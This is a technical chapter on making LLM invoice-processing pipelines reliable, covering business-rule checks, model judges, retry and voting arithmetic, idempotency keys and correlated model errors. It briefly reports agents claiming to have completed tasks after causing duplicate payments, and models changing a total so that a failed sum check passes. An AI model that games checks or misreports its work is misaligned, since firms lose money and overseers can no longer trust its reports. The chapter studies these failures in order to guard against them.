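Business rules are semantic checks, written in ordinary code, that compare an output with other figures or with the firm's records. Once written, they cost almost nothing to run on each invoice. If the first step had also extracted the tax and the total, a sum check would have caught the misread digit, because the misread €4,750 plus €830 in tax makes €5,580, while the invoice total is €4,980. An IBAN contains two check digits computed from the rest of the number, so code can detect any single misread digit. This check is useful because models read the IBAN less accurately than any other field in the invoice benchmark described earlier.

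A rule misses any error that doesn't affect the relation it tests. Another company's IBAN also has correct check digits, so the firm has to compare the number with its own record of the supplier. A sum check misses a misread amount if the model calculates the total from that amount instead of reading it off the page, because the figures then agree.

The firm's only business rule, a comparison with the purchase order, flagged the mismatch, but a model step could override it without new evidence.

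### Comparison with the source

A source check needs the output and the original document. The simplest kind searches the document's text for each extracted value. Suppose the model extracts 4,750 from a scanned invoice, but a separate text-recognition program reads the amount as 4,150. The search for 4,750 finds nothing, and the gate stops the invoice. If the program makes the same mistake as the model, the wrong amount passes.

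Checking that each extracted value appears in the source text catches invented values but passes real text entered in the wrong field. Barali and Paudel give the example of a model that had to list at least three requests from an email containing only one. It returned the request, a sentence of background and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan", all of which appear in the email. Across their tests in which the schema set a minimum number of entries, about 47% of the surplus entries passed such a check. On an invoice, the total of €4,980 would pass even if the model entered it as the amount before tax. A stricter check would also compare the label next to the number, but it is harder to write when suppliers use different layouts.

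The table assumes that the first step also extracts the tax and the total.

| Wrong output | Schema | Business rules | Search of the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| "About four thousand" as the amount | Stops it | Not reached | Not reached |
| €4,750 instead of €4,150 | Passes it | Sum check stops it | Stops it if the second reading is right |
| Due date in the invoice date field | Passes it | Usually pass it | Passes it |
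| Surcharge of €600 judged "acceptable" | Passes it | Pass it unless a rule limits surcharges | Cannot test it |

### A second model as judge

Arithmetic and text searches can't determine whether an order that mentions express delivery justifies a €600 surcharge. For such questions, a firm can give a second model the output, the documents and a list of criteria, and ask whether the output meets the criteria. This is usually the most expensive automatic check because it adds a model call to every case, and the second model can also be wrong.

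*Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a model judge caught one in five of the failures that human reviewers identified in production agents handling customer transactions. Research from 2024 found that GPT-4 and Claude detected far fewer errors in other models' answers than people did, and that asking the judge repeatedly didn't help. In Singh and Pawar's experiment with company accounts, however, every judge found more than half of the planted errors directly after extraction. One wrong figure is probably easier to spot than faults spread over a long conversation. Catch rates depend so much on the task that a firm has to measure a judge's performance on errors from its own pipeline.

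Judges also tend to favour answers from their own model family, meaning models by the same developer. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews several studies that found this preference. Some of it may be justified, since a strong judge's family may write better answers, but some of the studies adjusted for quality and still found a bias. One found it when judges scored answers against a list of criteria, which is close to what a gate does. A judge with this bias would probably miss more errors in its own family's output, but a preference for one answer over another doesn't show how many errors the judge misses. Using a judge from another family is an easy precaution, but its benefit is unclear.

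The benefit of using a second model to check the first may be small, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 84 cases in which one judge was confident and wrong. In 73 of them, the median verdict of three other model judges was the same wrong answer.

### The arithmetic of an imperfect check

Suppose a step gets 2% of its outputs wrong, and the check after it catches 80% of the wrong ones but also rejects 1% of the good ones. Of 10,000 invoices, 200 are wrong and 9,800 are right:

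| | Wrong | Right | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 40 | 9,702 | 9,742 | 0.41% |
| Rejected | 160 | 98 | 258 | 62% |

In general, if $e$ is the step's error rate, $c$ the share of errors that the check catches and $f$ the share of good outputs that it rejects, then

$$\text{share wrong among passed} = \frac{e(1-c)}{e(1-c)+(1-e)(1-f)}$$

$$\text{share wrong among rejected} = \frac{ec}{ec+(1-e)f}$$

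The check cuts the error rate to about a fifth of what it was, but it also rejects 98 good invoices, which someone has to review or the pipeline has to reprocess. If a judge caught only one error in five and had the same false alarm rate, 1.6% of the invoices it passed would be wrong, barely less than with no check. Only 29% of the invoices it rejected would be wrong.

As the model improves, a larger share of the invoices rejected by the same check are correct. If the step's error rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, only 16 of about 116 rejected invoices (14%) are wrong. Whoever handles the rejections will then see mostly correct invoices and may start to approve them without looking closely.

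The number of rejections is also a poor guide to the number of errors. If $R$ is the share of outputs that the check rejects, rearranging the sum $R = ec + (1-e)f$ gives

$$e = \frac{R-f}{c-f}$$

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and *Catching One in Five* applies it to model judges. With 258 rejections in 10,000, a catch rate of 80% and false alarms at 1%, it gives the correct error rate of 2%. But if the catch rate is really 20%, the same 258 rejections mean 8.3% of the invoices were wrong, about 830 instead of 200. The firm can't tell these two situations apart by counting rejections, so it has to compare some of the invoices that passed with their originals.

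## Retries, duplicate actions and recovery

When a check rejects an output, the easiest response is to run the step again. Software also repeats a request after an error message or when no reply arrives. The two kinds of retry can look identical in the code, but their risks differ. A retry after a technical fault usually loses nothing because there is no answer yet, while a retry after a rejection gives the model another chance to produce a wrong answer that passes the check.

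### Retries after technical faults

A model provider refuses a request with the error code 429 when a customer has sent too many, and with 503 when its servers are temporarily unavailable. The provider hasn't carried out the request in either case, so the pipeline can safely send it again. The usual method is exponential backoff, in which the software waits one second, then two, then four, and gives up after a fixed number of attempts. It adds a small random delay to each wait so that thousands of customers don't all retry at the same moment. If 5% of requests fail independently, three attempts in a row fail only once in 8,000 cases. During an outage the failures aren't independent, so the pipeline needs the limit on attempts. Once it reaches that limit, it should report a fault instead of carrying on without the output.

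A timeout leaves it unclear whether the request failed, because the provider may have done the work before the reply was lost. Repeating the request hardly matters when a model step only reads an invoice, since the firm just pays for two readings and uses one. If the step sends money, though, the firm may pay the supplier twice.

### The limit on retrying wrong answers

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability $p$, and the check accepts a share $f$ of wrong answers and a share $s$ of right ones. (In the previous section, $f$ stood for right answers that the check rejects.) On each try, the pipeline accepts a wrong answer with probability $pf$ and a right one with probability $(1-p)s$. Otherwise it rejects the answer, with probability $r = 1 - pf - (1-p)s$, and tries again. It reaches the third try only after two rejections, so the probability of accepting a wrong answer within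 $N$ tries is

$$pf\,(1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{N-1}) = pf\,\frac{1-r^N}{1-r}$$

The probability of accepting a right answer is the same expression with $(1-p)s$ in place of $pf$. The fraction therefore cancels when we compare the two:

$$\text{share wrong among accepted} = \frac{pf}{pf + (1-p)s}$$

$N$ does not appear in the result. More tries mean that the pipeline accepts more answers, but the same share of them is wrong. With a check that accepts 30% of wrong answers and 95% of right ones:

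| Case | Tries allowed | Right answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted | Rejected every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy ($p$ = 0.2) | 1 | 76% | 6% | 18% |
| | 3 | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| | Unlimited | 93% | 7% | 0% |
| Hard ($p$ = 0.8) | 1 | 19% | 24% | 57% |
| | 3 | 36% | 45% | 19% |
| | Unlimited | 44% | 56% | 0% |

Retries work well on the easy case. On the hard case, a single try ends in a visible rejection 57% of the time, and a person can deal with those rejections. With unlimited retries, every case is eventually accepted, but some of the visible rejections become silent failures, and the pipeline delivers a wrong answer 56% of the time instead of 24%.

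A check that relies on a model's judgement can realistically be this lenient. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a model verifier that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Iyengar's *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found that, on the same set, eight model judges accepted on average 50.7% of wrong answers and 93.1% of right ones.

Only the ratio of $f$ to $s$ affects the limit, so retries make most sense with a strict check. One scoring model in *Checking the Checkers* accepted just 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. In the hard case, about 12% of the answers it accepted would be wrong, and the pipeline would need about seven tries on average to get one accepted. The wrong answers in that test were artificial, and natural ones may be harder to spot.

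*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) demonstrated the limit on programming exercises. A program counted as accepted if it passed the exercise's original tests, and as right if it also passed a much larger set. Even with unlimited retries, several weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o. The share of wrong programs among those accepted also rose with the number of tries. The formula does not predict this rise because it describes one case at a time, while a real batch mixes easy and hard cases. Easy exercises passed within a few tries, so the later tries went mostly to hard ones.

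The same would happen with invoices. If 900 of 1,000 are like the easy case above and 100 are like the hard one, 10% of the answers accepted on the first try are wrong, compared with 33% of those accepted on the third try or later. The number of attempts is a warning sign that is easy to record, and a firm could send a person every invoice that needed a third try.

The number of tries worth making depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. When Stroebl and colleagues assumed that a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best cap was five tries or fewer for all four models they compared, even if computing was free. When the assumed harm was high enough, it was best not to use the model at all. Their models are old, but better models are still subject to the limit. A better model lowers $p$ but may raise $f$, because its mistakes are more plausible. Iyengar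 found that 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a small early model, passed the original tests, compared with 31% of GPT-4o's. A firm that upgrades its model should therefore measure again how often wrong answers pass its checks.

In a pipeline with several checked steps, the limit applies at each step. Liu and colleagues prove that allowing more retries makes a step less likely to run out of tries but does not make the accepted results more reliable. To guarantee that ten steps in a row are all right 95% of the time, each step can have at most about 0.5% wrong answers among those it accepts. If the error rate is higher and no later step repairs the errors, no number of retries can provide that guarantee.

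### When the tries are not independent

The formula also assumes that tries are independent and have the same chance of success. A systematic error breaks this assumption. In Iyengar's data, one small model solved mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If the problems had been equally hard and the tries independent, ten tries would have produced at least one right answer 96% of the time. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

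If the model wrongly reads €4,750 on every try, retrying is harmless as long as the check always gives the same verdict, but a model judge's verdict may vary. If the judge accepts a wrong figure 30% of the time, independently on each call, there is an 83% chance that it accepts €4,750 within five tries. Code can prevent this by storing each rejected value and automatically rejecting any retry that returns it.

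A pipeline can also return the rejected output to the model with an error message, which changes both $p$ and $f$ for the next try. A message such as "The date is missing" helps when the date is on the page, but otherwise it makes the model more likely to invent one, as do the compulsory form fields described in the previous section.

Messages from semantic checks need more care. Suppose the sum check fails because €4,750 plus €830 in tax does not make €4,980. Given that message, the model may reread the scan and return €4,150. But it may also keep the €4,750 and change the total to €5,580, which passes the check with two wrong figures instead of one. Passing the check has lost much of its value as evidence because the prompt now includes the condition to be met. It is safer to retry by asking for a fresh reading of the scan, without showing the model its earlier answer or the rule it broke.

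Feedback can also fail to correct the false belief behind an agent's actions. This helps explain why no response fully removed the error in the failed agent runs that Wang and colleagues studied. Most responses were retries or new plans, and the new plans typically changed the next action but kept the false belief, so the agent ended up in the same loop again.

### When an action may already have happened

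Unlike a bad reading of an invoice, a payment cannot be discarded once the pipeline has sent it. Retrying an outside action is safe only if the action is idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting an invoice's status to "approved" is idempotent, but sending €4,980 is not, because repeating it sends the money again.

In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a fault interrupts such an action. They ran office workflows in simulated systems, once normally and once with a fault, using software that retried failed requests up to three times with backoff. When the service had acted but its reply was lost, 53% of runs with two small Llama models and 66% of runs with the much newer Gemini 3.8 Flash ended with a duplicate. When the fault came before the service acted, the same retries caused no duplicates in any run where the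 model could do the task without a fault. Retrying with backoff is therefore the right response when a service refuses a request, but it risks repeating the action when only the reply was lost.

Models do better when they decide whether to retry. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran 25,930 trials with six simulated services, including billing, email and support tickets. When told to perform each action exactly once, the six strongest models duplicated an action in only 0.5% of trials in which a reply was lost. After a timeout, they usually checked whether the action had gone through. Adding automatic retries to the software beneath the models cut the share of trials in which every action was done exactly once from 72% to 50%. Firms therefore have reason to check whether their software libraries retry payments by default.

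Checking before a retry does not help if the original request is still on its way. In some trials, the service acted 90 seconds after the agent sent the request, when the agent had already seen a timeout. The same six models checked, found nothing, resent the request and caused a duplicate 56% of the time. When the network delivered a request twice without any error, the rate was 74%. Li also proves that no number of checks can guarantee a single action unless the sender knows the longest possible delay. With delays of up to two hours, software that waited an hour before checking handled only 84% of trials correctly.

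Duplicates were less common for actions the models could not look up (13%) than for those they could (about 30%). When the models could not look up an action, they mostly asked the simulated human operator, who always had the right answer. Otherwise, they relied on a record that was sometimes out of date. In 90% of the trials with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so these were silent failures too.

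### A double payment and its repair

Suppose the invoice pipeline has read everything correctly and an employee has approved the payment of €4,980. The supplier can still receive the money twice:

1. The pipeline saves a checkpoint, a copy of its current state, which lists the invoice as approved and unpaid.
2. The payment step sends the order, and the bank transfers €4,980.
3. The same step asks for a receipt. The request times out, and the step crashes before the pipeline has saved its new state.
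4. The pipeline restores the checkpoint, which still lists the invoice as unpaid.
5. The payment step runs again. The bank receives what looks like a new order and transfers another €4,980.

*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this double payment in LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents. In the demonstration, a hostile receipt service forced the crash, but an ordinary timeout at the same moment would also cause the double payment.

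Marking the invoice as paid before sending the money only creates the opposite problem, because a crash between the two steps leaves the supplier unpaid and the invoice marked as paid. Wu and colleagues tested both orders in 96 workflows, with a failure between the action and the record. Acting first went wrong in 90 of them, and recording first went wrong in 93.

The standard repair is an idempotency key, a label that identifies the intended action. The service stores each key with its result. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the stored result without acting a second time. With a key, the payment runs as follows:

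1. Before contacting the bank, code creates a key for this payment and saves it in the checkpoint with the amount and the account.
2. The payment step sends the order with the key, and the bank transfers €4,980.
3. The step crashes, and the pipeline restores the checkpoint, including the key.
4. The payment step sends the identical order with the same key. The bank recognises it and returns the result of the first transfer, and the pipeline marks the invoice as paid.

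In Li's trials, allowing a key on every action reduced the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. Agents repeated 432 late-arriving requests with the original key, and none caused a duplicate. Keys only work if the receiving service supports them. In UndoBench, where few services did, 45% of runs still had duplicates when keys were attached. With two newer models, supporting keys on every service raised the recovery rate from 33% to 97% and eliminated duplicates.

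### Why keys fail when a model rewrites the request

An idempotency key prevents duplicates only if the retry carries the same key as the original request. Ordinary software resends a saved request exactly, but an agent that restarts from a checkpoint writes the request again. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an agent transfer money through a simulated bank that detected duplicates by reference number. After a crash and a restore, the agent generated a new reference, and the bank accepted the transfer as a separate payment. Duplicate payments occurred in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without.

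Agents in Li's trials changed the key on a retry only twice, for example by adding "-retry1" to it. The results probably differ because Li's agents still had the first request in their conversation and could copy the key, whereas restoring the checkpoint had erased that request for Zheng's agents.

Code should therefore create the key from the identity of the payment, not the wording of the request. A key computed from the text changes when the model rephrases a remark. One computed from the supplier and the amount would block a second, legitimate payment of the same amount. The supplier's invoice number is better, but if a model step extracts it, a misread digit produces a new key. An internal number that the firm assigns when the invoice arrives avoids this, but an invoice sent twice gets two numbers, so the firm still needs its ordinary check for duplicate invoices.

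### Durable execution and rollback

Durable execution applies the same idea to the whole pipeline. The software logs the result of each completed step. After a crash, it runs the workflow again from the start but uses the logged results instead of repeating those steps. Because it reuses the model's logged answers rather than generating new ones, an amount that an employee approved can't change during recovery. A crash after the bank acts but before the log records it could still cause a second payment, so the payment needs a key as well.

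Zheng and colleagues surveyed twelve agent frameworks, including n8n, and found none that guarantees that an outside action happens exactly once. Users of n8n had reported repeated charges after retries. Zheng and colleagues propose logging every irreversible action and having a model compare each new request with the log after a restore. An equivalent request would return the earlier result, and a different one would need explicit permission. They have not built this yet, and the model could make mistakes when comparing requests. A fixed pipeline whose code builds the payment request from saved fields does not need this model comparison.

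Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint does not always fix a pipeline that has produced a wrong result without crashing. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs and found that restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated the error.

A checkpoint may also leave out part of what the pipeline needs. Wu and colleagues restored random checkpoints in 1,735 runs across five frameworks, and in 67% of them some relevant internal state no longer matched the checkpoint. In the invoice pipeline, an employee might correct an amount and mark it as checked. If a rollback then restores the old amount but leaves the mark in place, the wrong amount is marked as checked. Saving the amount and the mark together, or linking the mark to one version of the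 amount, prevents this. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of 435 works offered any mechanism for rollback.

### Undoing, holding back and limiting actions

If restoring a checkpoint can't reverse an action, the pipeline can take a second action to compensate for it. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described this approach in 1987 and called it a saga. The designer divides a long process into steps and defines a compensating action for each. If the fourth step fails, the software compensates for the third, then the second, then the first. For an invoice, that might mean requesting the money back, posting a reversing entry in the accounts and reopening the purchase order.

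Some actions have no adequate compensation. A firm can send a correction after a mistaken email but can't make the recipient forget the first one, and PocketOS could not undelete a database whose backups had been deleted with it. Compensation can also fail, for example if the supplier has gone bankrupt. More importantly here, a saga compensates only when something reports a failure. The misread €4,750 causes no failure that the software can detect, so it triggers no compensation.

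A process that stops halfway through a change is harder to repair than one that loses a reply. Sah and colleagues interrupted four workflows while they were changing several things at once, such as database tables. No run recovered with plain retries or with a key on each request. Checking the state before retrying worked in 26% of the runs, all of them in the one workflow where the software could inspect the partial result and continue from it. To make such a process recoverable, a designer has to provide a way to inspect each intermediate state and a permitted action for repairing it.

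Holding an action back until everything else is finished is often easier than undoing it. In a staged commit, the pipeline prepares the payment and puts it in a queue, and a separate code step sends it only after all checks have passed. Until then, no money has moved, so the firm can simply cancel the payment. Wang and colleagues note that staging removes the need to undo actions wherever the firm can postpone them, which is usually possible with invoices because they aren't due for days or weeks. The queue also lets code check each day's payments for duplicate invoice numbers. An employee's approval must cover the exact amount and account in the queue, and any later change to either should cancel the approval. Otherwise the staged payment can differ from the one the employee saw.

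Researchers have built several systems of this kind for agents. Li lists SagaLLM (2025) and Cordon (2026) among those that offer transactions or compensation. Li also lists AgentRewind (2026), which rewinds an agent's conversation and files but treats outside calls as irreversible and takes their results from a log. All of these systems depend on someone identifying which actions are irreversible.

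Spending limits reduce the damage from errors that other checks miss. They work best when code or the bank enforces them and no model step can override them. The firm could, for example, cap total payments on each purchase order at 2% above its value including tax. For the €4,980 order, the cap would be €5,079.60. This would stop both the €5,700 payment caused by the misread digit and the second €4,980 in the double payment, even if nobody had detected the error. Genuine surcharges above 2% would go to a person. Errors below the cap would still pass, so a daily limit for the whole pipeline is also useful in case a small error recurs on hundreds of invoices.

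## Voting and the problem of shared errors

A retry calls the model again only after a check has rejected its first answer. With voting, code makes several calls from the start and picks the most common answer. The calls can go to one model or to different models. In the invoice pipeline, code might send the same scan in five calls, get €4,150 from four and €4,750 from one, and pass on €4,150. Voting doesn't need a record of the right amount, so a firm can use it when it has nothing to compare an output with. However, it requires five calls here instead of one.

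### The arithmetic of independent votes

Suppose each of five voters is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, and all wrong voters give the same wrong answer. The majority is wrong when three, four or five voters are wrong. The probability that three particular voters are wrong and the other two right is $0.05^3 \times 0.95^2$, and there are ten ways to choose the three. Adding the cases with four and five wrong voters gives

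$$10\,(0.05)^3(0.95)^2 + 5\,(0.05)^4(0.95) + (0.05)^5 = 0.00116$$

or about 0.12%. Of 10,000 invoices, a single voter would misread 500 and the majority about 12. For any odd number of voters $n$ with error rate $e$, the sum is

$$P(\text{majority wrong}) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} e^k (1-e)^{n-k}$$

A vote on an amount can do better than this, because random misreadings tend to scatter over several values and the right figure can win with fewer than half the votes.

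The Condorcet jury theorem of 1785 states that if voters are independent and each is right more often than wrong, adding voters brings the probability that the majority is right closer to 1. The second condition matters as much as the first, because voting makes the model's usual answer to a case more likely to win, whether that answer is right or wrong. If a supplier's typeface makes the model read the 1 as a 7 on 60% of tries, a majority of five gives the wrong amount 68% of the time, and a majority of 25 gives it 85% of the time.

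### What a shared cause does to the vote

Now let half of each voter's errors come from a shared cause, such as a smudge that makes every voter see a 7. Each voter is still wrong 5% of the time. The shared cause affects 2.5% of invoices, and all five voters are wrong on those. On the other 97.5%, each voter errs independently at a rate $i$ that keeps its total at 5%:

$$0.025 + 0.975\,i = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad i = 0.0256$$

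With an error rate of 0.0256, the majority formula gives 0.00016. The majority's total error rate is therefore

$$0.025 + 0.975 \times 0.00016 = 0.0252$$

or about 2.5%. The firm gets 252 wrong amounts instead of 12. Some 250 of them come from the shared cause, and they would remain with 500 voters. They are also unanimous, so a rule that sends split votes to a person would miss them.

Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure, and the beta factor is the share of failures it accounts for. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) uses a slightly different version, in which all voters share one outcome with probability $\rho$ and are otherwise independent. When $\rho$ is one half, the five voters' majority is wrong 2.6% of the time, which is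 nearly the same result.

In that version, $\rho$ is also the correlation between any two voters' errors: 0 if they are independent and 1 if the voters always fail together. Researchers often convert it into an effective number of votes. Among $n$ independent voters, the share of wrong votes has a variance of $e(1-e)/n$. If the average correlation is $\rho$, as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) sets out, the variance is larger by a factor of $1+(n-1)\rho$. The same variance would come from a smaller number of independent voters:

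$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

At a correlation of 0.3 between votes, eight votes are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones, and adding more votes cannot raise this effective number above 3.3. The effective number summarizes how much the votes overlap, but it does not give the majority's error rate. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tested an obvious way to reduce the overlap on competition mathematics, giving each voter a different strategy such as working backwards, and found that it did not help.

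### A million steps without an error

The strongest result in favour of voting comes from the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least $2^{20}-1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting to get GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that was no longer new, to make every move correctly. Without voting, a model that got one move in 1,000 wrong would make about 1,050 mistakes.

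The task was first split into single moves. Each call received the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned one move and the resulting position. No call received the rest of the history.

For each move, the system then collected votes until one answer was ahead of every other by $k$ votes. Suppose a vote is right with probability $p$ and all wrong votes agree. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer $k$ ahead, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and every wrong vote for a right one. The swapped sequence ends with the wrong answer $k$ ahead. The original has $k$ more right votes than wrong ones, so it is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely as its mirror image. The same ratio holds for every such pair, which gives

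$$P(\text{right answer wins}) = \frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}$$

If one vote in 1,000 is wrong, a lead of two results in about one wrong move in a million, and the chance of a perfect run is 35%. A lead of three, which Meyerson and colleagues used, reduces this to one wrong move in a billion and raises the chance of a perfect run to 99.9%. This rule also uses votes more efficiently than a fixed panel, because it adds votes only when the answers disagree. If voters are wrong 5% of the time, a lead of three takes 3.3 votes on average and fails in 0.015% of cases, compared with 0.12% for a fixed panel of five.

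The system also discarded every response that was malformed or longer than 750 tokens and asked again, whereas other software often tries to repair malformed responses. Meyerson and colleagues found that malformed or very long responses were a sign of confused reasoning. Responses of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, and in one example the model made an early mistake and then repeated the same reasoning until it ran out of space. This confusion tended to recur on the same moves. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on one or two moves at most. The number was much higher when the software accepted long responses and repaired malformed ones, and discarding them reduced it.

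One move still needed 18 votes. Two of the published wrong answers for it contain the same error, mistaking the bottom disk on a peg for the top one. But they describe the resulting position differently, so the system counted them as different answers and split the wrong votes between them.

Voting suits this puzzle better than it suits most office tasks. Every move has exactly one right answer, the few lines of input contain everything needed to find it, and code can compare two answers character by character. The researchers supplied the strategy, so they knew in advance how to divide the work. They could also compute the right moves to measure the error rate before the full run. They acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle, and chose it to test whether models can carry out a known plan. They leave open how well the method works when a model has to devise the plan.

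The researchers' test for shared errors is the most useful part of their work for a firm. They ran the model twice on the same 10,000 moves, and no move was wrong both times. A firm could do the same with 1,000 invoices whose amounts it has verified. Two readers that are each wrong on 5% of the invoices would both be wrong on two or three if their errors were independent, and on about 26 if they shared half their errors. An invoice amount is a short, exact answer, so voting may work well if the readers are rarely wrong on the same invoice. Voting is poorly suited to deciding whether express delivery justifies a €600 surcharge, because none of the voters has the evidence to answer that question.

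### A vendor's case for voting

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, propose voting for business work in general. They work for Lyzr, a vendor of AI agents, and take the name from a manufacturing standard of 3.4 defects per million. Their system divides a job into small actions and runs each one five times, using several cheap models. It groups answers with similar meanings and accepts the largest group. If the vote is too divided, it adds as many as eight more voters. In one example, the system compared a $47,832.15 invoice with a contract and found an overcharge of $234.18.

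The paper reports that five votes reduce a 5% error rate to 0.11%, and that up to thirteen reduce it to 3.4 defects per million. The first assumption behind these figures is that errors are independent. According to an appendix, the defect rates "follow directly from the binomial probability formula", the same sum as above. They therefore seem to be calculations, although the paper presents them as results from three business uses. For thirteen voters, the formula gives about one defect per million rather than 3.4.

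Patel and colleagues do consider correlated errors. They report a correlation of about 0.08 between different model families and give an upper bound on the majority's error rate, where $P_{\text{ind}}$ is the rate for independent voters:

$$P(\text{majority wrong}) \le \rho e + (1-\rho)\,P_{\text{ind}}$$

With a correlation of 0.08 and voters that are wrong 5% of the time, the first term alone is 0.4%, or 4,000 defects per million, more than a thousand times the headline figure. The paper nonetheless gives about 0.99 as the highest correlation that eleven voters can tolerate. Under its own bound, even thirteen voters are guaranteed to meet the target only if the correlation is below about 0.00005.

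Cutting errors from 5% to 0.4% would still be worth the extra calls for many firms. Patel and colleagues also concede that voting cannot correct a bias all the models share. The case for their design depends on whether different models' errors have a correlation as low as 0.08, and other researchers have measured much higher values.

### How often models fail together

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran the largest controlled test of this question, reported in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*. They preregistered their hypotheses, sample sizes and main analysis before collecting the data. The test used 18,000 simulated retail and finance tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction against a limit, and code scored the results. In each task, one agent passed its work to a second. The first agent always used Mistral Small, and the second used the same model, a smaller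 model from the same vendor, or a model from Google. Each pairing ran on 6,000 tasks.

| Second agent | Both failed | At least one failed | Overlap | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 2,177 | 2,418 | 90% | 784 |
| Another model, same vendor | 2,289 | 3,112 | 74% | 131 |
| Another model, other vendor | 1,987 | 2,501 | 79% | 107 |

The odds ratio is the odds that the second agent fails when the first fails, divided by the odds that it fails when the first succeeds. It would be 1 for independent agents. The overlap is lowest in the middle row mainly because that small model failed on 757 tasks, about 13%, where the first agent succeeded. The odds ratio is less sensitive to such differences in failure rates, though Bhardwaj and colleagues chose to lead with it only after seeing the data.

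Switching to a different model clearly reduced the dependence, but a good deal of it remained. Switching vendors as well made no measurable further difference, since the gap between 131 and 107 is within sampling error. Bhardwaj and colleagues had predicted a drop at both steps and report that the second did not occur. They tested only one model of each kind, so the result doesn't show that the vendor never matters.

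Some of the joint failures may have occurred because the second agent received bad work from the first, but that can't be the whole explanation. In a smaller secondary experiment, agents worked on the same tasks without seeing each other's output, and two copies of the same model still had an overlap of 83% to 85%. These models were small, failed in well over a third of the tasks, and ran at a temperature of 0.2, which makes repeated answers more alike. Joint failures should be rarer with stronger models. When Grok 4.5 was the first agent, both agents failed on only 33 of 1,901 tasks, though we would expect about two if their failures were independent.

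Better models may even share more of their remaining errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. Agreement was higher between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some agreement above 33% is expected, since some wrong options would tempt any reader, but shared errors make a vote less reliable whatever their cause.

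In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote cannot identify which one.

Panels of model judges have the same weakness. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. On the main set of 1,000 sentence pairs, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. Independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%, and giving better judges more weight closed little of that gap. All nine judges gave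 the same answer on 319 pairs, and were wrong on 29 of them. Kohli deliberately included pairs on which people disagree, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

Changing the prompt or the model family doesn't eliminate shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) varied both, along with training seeds, and its ten judges were still worth about 3.5 independent votes. A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels for online shops, and although they were worth only 2.6 independent votes, together they outperformed every individual judge. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so a firm adding one more voter should probably choose a different family rather than another prompt.

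### When the vote itself goes wrong

Tunctürk and colleagues compared a vote among three models with the best single model on a task similar to reading invoices. Each model read images of a European Chemicals Agency page and listed the hazard codes for a substance, and a program kept the codes that at least two models reported. GPT-5-mini made no errors in 90 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash made 7 in 87, and the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B made 30 in 90. The vote failed once in 90 runs, which was far better than Qwen2.5-VL-3B but not clearly better than GPT-5-mini.

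The researchers picked only nine substances by hand and ran each one ten times per model. All seven of Gemini's failures were on the same substance, so the 270 calls provide much less evidence than 270 independent trials would. When the researchers counted each substance only once, they could not distinguish the vote's performance from the best model's. A vote still has some value as a safeguard, because a firm may not know in advance which of three models will be best on its own documents, or whether an update will make one of them worse.

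The vote's only failure came from its fallback rule. Gemini's server was unavailable, so the two remaining models had to agree, and Qwen left out a code that GPT-5-mini had found. A vote needs a rule for missing models, but here an obvious technical fault in one model led to an unflagged omission in the result.

In general, if the voting step fails with probability $v$ and the voters produce a wrong result with probability $\Phi$, then

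$$P(\text{wrong}) = v + (1-v)\,\Phi$$

Adding more voters cannot bring this below $v$. In the chemical example, a voting step that failed 5% of the time would have cancelled most of the advantage over using Gemini, the middle model, alone.

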